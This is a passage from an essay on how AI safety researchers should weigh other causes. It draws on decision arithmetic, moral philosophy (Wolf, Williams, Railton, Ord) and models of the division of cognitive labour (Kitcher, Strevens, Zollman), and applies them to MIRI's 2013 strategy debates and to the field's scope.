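| Time between reviews | Reviewing | Noticing late | Total hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 480 | 2 | 482 |
| One year | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Two years | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Five years | 8 | 125 | 133 |

The best interval here is about 15 months, but anything from one to two years is nearly as good. The inputs are invented, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. If the 5% chance were 20%, the best interval would fall only to about eight months.

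Frequent reviews are worse than they look in the table, because people make mistakes in them. If a researcher had a 2% chance at each review of deciding to leave for a cause that wasn't better, reviewing monthly would lead to that mistake in more than one year out of five.

Moving also takes time. If the researcher must retrain for a year, doing no useful work in that time, and is then 50% more effective, they break even three years after they start retraining. Someone who expects powerful AI to make their work irrelevant within three years shouldn't make that move. The same reasoning applies to an epidemiologist thinking of moving into AI safety. Short timelines make AI more urgent, but they also leave less time to make up for the work lost while retraining.

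A longer interval gives people more time to become attached to their choice. Treating ten years spent on AI safety as a reason in itself to spend an eleventh is the sunk-cost fallacy, because nobody can get those years back. The skills acquired in that time are a good reason to stay if they will still be useful. A researcher can separate the two by asking what they would advise someone with the same skills who had spent no time in the field.

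Motivated reasoning is hard to detect. A researcher's salary, friends and reputation may all depend on believing that AI is dangerous and that their project helps. The bias can also favor leaving, since work on malaria may look unusually attractive in the week an experiment fails. Setting a date in advance for reviewing their choice of cause prevents researchers from reconsidering it whenever they feel discouraged, or putting the review off because they fear the answer.

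Deciding in advance what would count as a reason to leave also helps. 80,000 Hours set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A forum user called untanglerfish asked for something more definite, such as a public promise to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Benchmarks can turn out to measure the wrong thing, so following such a promise mechanically would be unwise. But if investment or models fell short of a published target, the staff would at least have to explain why they were carrying on.

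### Help, abstain or oppose?

A person who is sure of their cause may still have to decide how to treat other causes. If they had a chance to help the economy grow, as in Yudkowsky's question, they could help when it takes little time or money, stay out of it, or work against it.

An AI safety researcher can easily justify a small favor to another cause, even one that has no effect on AI. Spending ten minutes introducing two malaria researchers to each other would probably do more good than ten more minutes of AI safety research.

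The choice is harder when helping another cause slightly harms the mission. Suppose a friend asks a safety researcher to spend a Saturday fixing software for a poor country's electricity grid. The repair would save ten lives by keeping hospitals running, and it would let businesses produce an extra $10 million of goods. But the researcher believes that economic growth brings unfriendly AI closer.

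Christiano guessed that, if Yudkowsky was right, an extra 1% of output for a year makes the future 0.002% worse. One percent of the world economy is roughly $1 trillion, and $10 million is a hundred-thousandth of that. If "worse" means a greater chance that everyone dies, an extra $10 million of output does harm equivalent to 1.6 deaths among the eight billion people now alive, before allowing for the chance that Yudkowsky was wrong. Ten lives outweigh that harm, so the researcher should help.

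Counting future people can reverse this. With a trillion of them at stake, the harm rises to 200 lives. Yudkowsky's odds for his argument multiplied to at least 50%, so the expected loss is at least 100 lives, which is a strong case for abstaining. Christiano put the probability below 1%, which lowers the expected loss to fewer than two lives and makes a good case for helping.

The arithmetic that favors abstaining also counts against saving a stranger's life. A stranger who collapses in the street might go on to produce $1 million of goods if an ambulance comes. By the calculation used against the electricity grid, saving the stranger would mean the loss of about ten future lives. Hardly anyone would accept this as a reason not to call the ambulance. The calculation is much more likely to be wrong, perhaps because nobody knows whether such tiny, distant effects are even good or bad.

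Helping another cause makes sense when the good is large and direct and the harm to AI safety is remote. Abstaining makes more sense when the cause is closely connected to AI. For example, a researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast can reasonably decline to help a friend lobby for new chip factories, even if the factories would also create jobs.

Opposing a cause needs a better justification than declining to support it. One reader in 2013 suspected that Yudkowsky's question about economic growth reflected status quo bias, and asked whether the same person should take opportunities to slow growth if it were already two percentage points higher. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, sees no deep difference between declining to add $10 million to the economy and destroying $10 million already in it. Most other people think that harming someone is harder to justify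 than failing to help them. Consequentialists also have practical reasons to hesitate, because the damage is certain, the benefit is speculative, and the victims may become enemies of AI safety.

### Is total devotion a good ideal?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone should give a single moral aim so much control over their life. In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf described a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has none left for reading novels or learning the oboe. Wolf thought that moral goodness is one kind of excellence among others, and that a life without such interests lacks something valuable even if the saint is sincere and happy. She thought we can reasonably not want to live that life or have our friends live it.

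If this argument is right, a researcher may play the oboe. It is less clear that other moral causes have any claim on the researcher, since a moral saint could divide the day between malaria and AI and still never play an instrument.

In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and the research will go faster. A utilitarian would probably tell him to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored how closely George's convictions were tied to who he was. He argued that asking George to set them aside whenever that would produce a better overall result attacks his integrity, because it treats him as a channel between everyone's projects and that result.

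A researcher who has supported animal welfare since childhood might use Williams's argument to answer a colleague who wants them to drop that cause for AI. But the argument also applies to devotion to AI safety. If preventing an AI disaster is the central project of someone's life, they needn't abandon it just because a calculation gives pandemic research a 5% advantage.

Consequentialists can reply that people with deep attachments often do more good than people who calculate constantly. In a 1984 paper, Peter Railton described Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is unhappy, although the fare could have helped to pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip may not have had the best results, but Juan may still have the best character for him to have, if he would do less good over his lifetime as the kind of person who could stay at home.

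Williams's sympathisers will find this reply too conditional, because it would require Juan to become colder if he ever found a reliable way to do so that made him more useful. Consequentialists can accept that and add that a drought, or a real danger of extinction, is exactly when someone's personal projects should give way.

*Effective altruism in the garden of ends* rejects that kind of sacrifice as a general rule and finds no sturdy philosophical grounds for treating other ends as less important. It compares a person's ends to the jobs in a tribe, which needs people to build shelters as well as people to find food, "unless there's a pressing emergency". Many AI safety researchers believe that there is one. People can drop everything for a night to fight a fire, but the tribe would still need shelters during an emergency that lasted ten years.

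### What can people with different causes do for each other?

Helping another cause looks less like a sacrifice if its supporters give something back. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a little about global poverty, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to donate 1% of her income to poor countries if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better for it.

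This works even for people on opposite sides of an issue. Ord imagined two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposing sides of the gun control debate. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam instead. A growth campaigner who wants faster approval for data centres could make the same deal with an AI safety supporter who wants slower approval, without settling their disagreement about growth.

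The deal can work even if the two sides aren't equally effective. Suppose each donor thinks their own lobbyists are twice as good as the other side's. Each then values the two $1,000 gifts together at a net $500 to their own campaign. Sending the $2,000 to a malaria charity is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar of their own side's lobbying. An AI safety supporter who thinks lobbying does 100 times as much good per dollar as the charity should refuse. People who rate their own cause further above all others can accept fewer of these trades.

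Trust is the main practical difficulty. The donors can show each other receipts, but it is much harder for either to prove that they would otherwise have funded the lobbyists. Ord noticed that if nobody can enforce the deal or find out that it was broken, most forms of consequentialism imply that a donor should break it whenever doing so produces better results. A person with a strict rule against lying is a safer partner. AI safety researchers who are known to put the mission above every other commitment may therefore find that few people want to make agreements with them.

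Markets for these exchanges have had mixed success. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to cancel Democratic and Republican donations against each other and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts.

Supporters of different causes can also help each other without tracking who owes what. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky observed that many causes benefit when people learn to think more clearly, whether they want to legalise marijuana or prevent an AI disaster. He thought it was fine that some of the people he taught would not support his own project. If other movements did the same, each would lose some of the people it had trained and gain some whom others had trained. This requires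 supporters to stop promoting their own cause for a while, even though they think it is the best one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that telling people a cause is the best one wins much support. He recalled hearing that his side had little success with "This is the best thing you can do", while the X-Prize Foundation did very well by offering rich people a cool thing they could do. Claiming that a cause is the best requires much more proof and invites people to feel worse about the good they have already done. He thought hearing about an extra cause might even increase how much people give in total, because they don't treat all their money as a single fund. He based this on one anecdote and some general psychology, so it is a hypothesis that fundraisers could test.

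He put limits on this tolerance. Someone whose project is to teach salsa dancing can't expect others to treat it as part of human progress, and if a group recruits from the common effort without ever mentioning other causes, people working on those causes might stop mentioning the group. Within those limits, a safety researcher who gives a talk on forecasting to a global health charity can leave AI out of it. Some of the audience may turn to AI later, and the rest will be better at their charity work, such as distributing bed nets.

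## Who in the field should know about what?

An individual researcher can reasonably leave economics to somebody else. But if everyone in AI safety does so, a funder who needs to know whether economic growth matters to the mission will have nobody to ask. If growth becomes fashionable, fifty people may each spend a month on it when one person's report would have been enough for all of them. Philosophers of science study this problem as the division of cognitive labour, which is how a research community distributes questions and methods among its members.

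### When should a minority try the less promising idea?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance. The chemists are rational, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

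In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds rises with the number of people, *n*, who use it:

Chance of success = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the method's highest possible chance of success, with unlimited people, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that only one of the methods can work, so their chances can be added together.

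Suppose there are ten chemists, *p* is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and *k* is 0.3 for both.

| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 9 | 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

Four of the ten chemists should build models, even though using X-rays is twice as promising as building models. The tenth person to use X-rays adds only one percentage point to the community's chances of success, while the first person to build models adds almost eight.

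The four model-builders only have to see themselves as part of a group that is trying both methods, not believe that their own is better. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the theory, which turned out to be right.

This is compatible with Landsburg's advice that small donors should choose one charity. Each chemist uses one method, and the community covers both methods because chemists choose differently.

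A small field also has more reason to concentrate than a large one. With the same figures, a group of three chemists should all use X-rays, and only a fourth should build models. When a handful of people worked on friendly AI in 2013, moving one of them to economics would have taken a large share of the field's researchers, whereas a field with hundreds can spare several.

### What makes people spread out?

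Kitcher thought selfish chemists might divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose ten chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 5.7% chance. Someone who leaves to build models alone has a 7.8% chance, so a selfish chemist would switch. A second person would also improve their chances by switching, but a third would not. The community ends up with two model-builders and a 68% chance of success, which is close to the best possible.

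The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and rivals get little or nothing, however close they were. Strevens argued that this apparently unfair rule helps distribute researchers among projects in a way that benefits society. He also considered a scheme that rewards researchers according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success, which would produce the ideal split of six and four in the example.

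Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule discourages people from repeating experiments, because confirming someone else's discovery earns little credit. The rule also gives researchers little reason to learn economics on behalf of their colleagues. A clear summary of what economists know about growth could save an AI safety organisation months of work, but it would earn little credit because it contains no discovery, so somebody will probably have to pay for it.

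People also need to know what others are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one with the same reward. When all the scientists could see one another's choices, they divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see only about 37% of the others, most chose the easy project. When each could see fewer than about one in eight, nobody chose the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few people on the easy project will think it still needs help, even if hundreds are already working on it.

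Some projects have no chance of success until several people join. If model-building needed at least four chemists, nobody would gain by switching to it alone. Kitcher proposed having laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once. In AI safety, a funder can do this by paying for four positions on a neglected problem.

### Can researchers share too much?

Knowing what colleagues are working on is different from knowing their results. In computer simulations of how scientists share results, Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

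For example, suppose doctors know that the standard treatment works for 50% of patients, but don't know that a new one works for 55%. The new treatment has about a 13% chance of helping eight or fewer of the first 20 patients. If every hospital hears about this result, they may all abandon the new treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would show it was better. If only a few hospitals hear about the result, the others will keep testing the new treatment. But a community that shares less also takes longer to agree on the right answer.

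Something similar happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a researcher called Palmer examined samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs. His stain doesn't show the relevant bacteria well, but the study was so persuasive that most researchers ignored the possibility of stomach bacteria for about 20 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for discovering that bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

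This is a weak argument for secrecy, because *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) found that Zollman's result depends on the numbers he put into the model. A better remedy is to keep people from all adopting the same view too quickly. In a related model by the philosopher Jingyi Wu, people who always copied the best available solution could get stuck with a poor one, while those who copied any solution better than their own explored more alternatives.

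AI safety organisations could publish lists of who is working on what, and ask researchers to write down their own estimates before reading anyone else's. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Common answers included being too insular, thinking too little independently and ignoring policy. However, the sample wasn't representative and included nobody from MIRI, which many respondents criticised.

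### MIRI's narrow mission

MIRI's leaders had to defend their division of labour at the 2013 strategy meeting. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Muehlhauser explained that for most of its history MIRI had also worked on strategy, built a community and taught people to reason better. MIRI could now concentrate on technical research, partly because organisations with broader missions, including the Center for Applied Rationality and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had taken over this other work.

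Karnofsky thought the technical problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky. He wanted friendly AI to become a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of academics. This appealed less to Yudkowsky because he couldn't imagine how everyone could learn to build a friendly AI without someone learning to build a dangerous one five years earlier.

Steinhardt pointed out that MIRI wasn't engaging with entire academic fields, each of which probably contained at least one good idea. Yudkowsky doubted this, since it was hard enough to do useful work on friendly AI on purpose, "let alone by accident". If Steinhardt was right, that would be a reason for someone to search those fields and report back, but it wouldn't justify sending MIRI's few theorists to search them all.

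Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kept academics from helping. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a problem by its importance, while Yudkowsky thought many other things were going wrong. If Karnofsky was right, an AI safety organisation can get good work from an economist who has never worried about AI, as long as the organisation chooses the question.

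### Four jobs

Technical researchers should learn about outside subjects that affect how they design experiments, but few other outside subjects affect their decisions at work. Someone planning a ten-year project needs to know whether powerful AI is likely to arrive before it ends, but can take that estimate from a forecaster. Technical researchers don't need to judge economic policy, speak about it or act on it to do their job.

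The researcher still needs to talk to people who think about strategy. Muehlhauser expected some strategic insights, such as how much harder it is to build a friendly AI than a merely powerful one, to come only from trying to solve the technical problems. He was also starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so that technical researchers would think about the larger plan.

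A strategist, who works out what the field should do and in what order, has to learn about many more subjects and often form opinions on them. In 2013, for example, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get people to act on safety warnings, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei said that a US defence research agency had declined to fund some synthetic biology work because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would now respond to a warning as Roosevelt had responded to Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb. If Karnofsky and Amodei were right, MIRI had more reason to persuade others to work on the problem.

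Yudkowsky also said that much of his strategy reflected the experience of Foresight, a group that had tried and failed to engage academics on nanotechnology. Amodei, a biophysicist, thought Foresight was wrong about some of the science. If academics ignored Foresight because its claims were weak, its failure is little evidence of how they would treat a strong argument about AI. So his strategy depended partly on the physics of tiny computers, a subject hardly anyone would have put on an AI safety reading list. A strategist should share such judgments with colleagues, who can correct them, but need not campaign on them.

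Funders have to compare causes to divide money between them, and a better comparison can easily justify a week's study. They also need to know which questions nobody is studying, since they can create a team large enough to make progress on them. They should explain their grants publicly, but funding a malaria charity doesn't oblige them to comment on a country's health policy.

Public advocates should be the most careful about what they say, because speaking is their job. They need to learn enough to answer legislators' questions, such as whether limits on AI would slow economic growth. To answer that one well, they would cite an economist's estimate and explain how uncertain it is. They don't need their own theory of growth, but they have to judge whether the estimate is good enough to repeat. They have the least reason to volunteer opinions on unrelated disputes. If their bill includes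 help for workers who lose their jobs, though, they must be ready to defend that too.

One person may do several of these jobs, as Muehlhauser did when he ran MIRI. But how much they engage with other causes should depend on which job they are doing at the time. A theorist asked to advise a foundation for a week has good reason to form a view on pandemics that week, and can stop following the subject afterwards.

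### How to rely on someone else's work

A strategist who wants to know whether faster economic growth makes AI more dangerous could pay an economist to write two pages on the question instead of studying growth for three months. For the strategist to rely on those pages safely, the economist should cite sources, state how confident they are, and name someone who disagrees.

The economist might write that in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth is better when all technologies speed up together, but that there is a 60% chance this doesn't hold for AI. They could add that Shulman doubts whether richer countries become safer if they still fear their rivals.

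Naming the sources lets the strategist check them and see whether a second report is independent or relies on the same paper as the first. For example, comparing Yudkowsky's claim about Japan's recovery with official growth figures would have exposed his mistake.

When the economist states a confidence, the strategist can tell whether more research is worthwhile. If the strategist would keep the same plan whether the chance was 20% or 90%, the economist's 60% is accurate enough. If the plan would change at 50%, the strategist has reason to ask why the economist didn't say 45%.

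The dissenter shows that the conclusion depends on an assumption about whether countries use their wealth to buy safety, so the strategist can ask an expert on international relations about that one point. Without a named dissenter, the strategist may not find out that the point is controversial.

If the whole field relies on the same two pages by one person, one mistake will mislead everyone, a danger that Zollman's simulations illustrate. Suppose an economist gets questions like this wrong 20% of the time. If the field follows the majority view of three such economists whose mistakes are independent, it will be wrong only about 10% of the time. Three economists who studied under the same professor would help less. A second opinion is worth paying for when a large grant depends on the answer, but probably not when a researcher is just curious.

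### Should AI safety take on more problems?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that making AI systems follow the right goals is only part of preparing for them. If AI speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years, people may also have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who use AI to hold on to power, a race to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare matters. The paper also argues that we can't always leave these problems for future AI systems to solve.

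*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra et al., 2025) argues that the field should give more attention to jobs and inequality. It recommends support for workers as AI changes the labour market, and an international copyright licensing system that would pay people whose work companies use to train AI models.

The obvious objection is that a field that takes on all these problems could lose its purpose. Almost everything in the economy will involve AI, so "AI safety" might come to mean little more than "good policy". Much of a donation meant to prevent human extinction could go to copyright reform. Researchers might also drift towards the problems that are easiest to publish on or most popular with politicians, leaving too few people working on the hardest technical ones.

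Supporters of a wider field can reply that its purpose was always to prevent disaster, and that an AI-assisted dictatorship would be a disaster. McLean found that some safety experts already worried about extreme inequality, institutional collapse or a gradual loss of human control, as well as a sudden AI takeover. If they are right, someone who works only on alignment could succeed at it and still not prevent a disaster.

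Kitcher's model supports working on neglected problems, up to a point. When hundreds of people work on alignment and hardly anyone works on preventing AI-assisted coups, the next person may do more good by working on coup prevention, even if alignment is the more important problem. This fails if the neglected problem is much less important or very hard to make progress on. We also can't use the model to compare extinction with unemployment, because Kitcher's chemists all wanted the same thing.

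A field can widen without each researcher widening their interests. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions, as well as individual choices, determine how a scientific community divides its work. To study AI and employment, an institute can hire labour economists. Alignment researchers can answer the economists' questions about what AI systems are likely to be able to do, then go back to their own work.

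Separate budgets would ease much of the worry about purpose. A foundation could keep one fund for preventing extinction and another for helping workers, and require each applicant to explain what the project would change. A study of whether mass unemployment would lead governments to abandon safety rules might qualify for the first fund. Work on copyright licensing probably wouldn't, though it could be a good use of the second. Hazra and colleagues may be right that people's livelihoods deserve more attention for their own sake, but someone whose mission is to prevent extinction can agree and leave that work to others.
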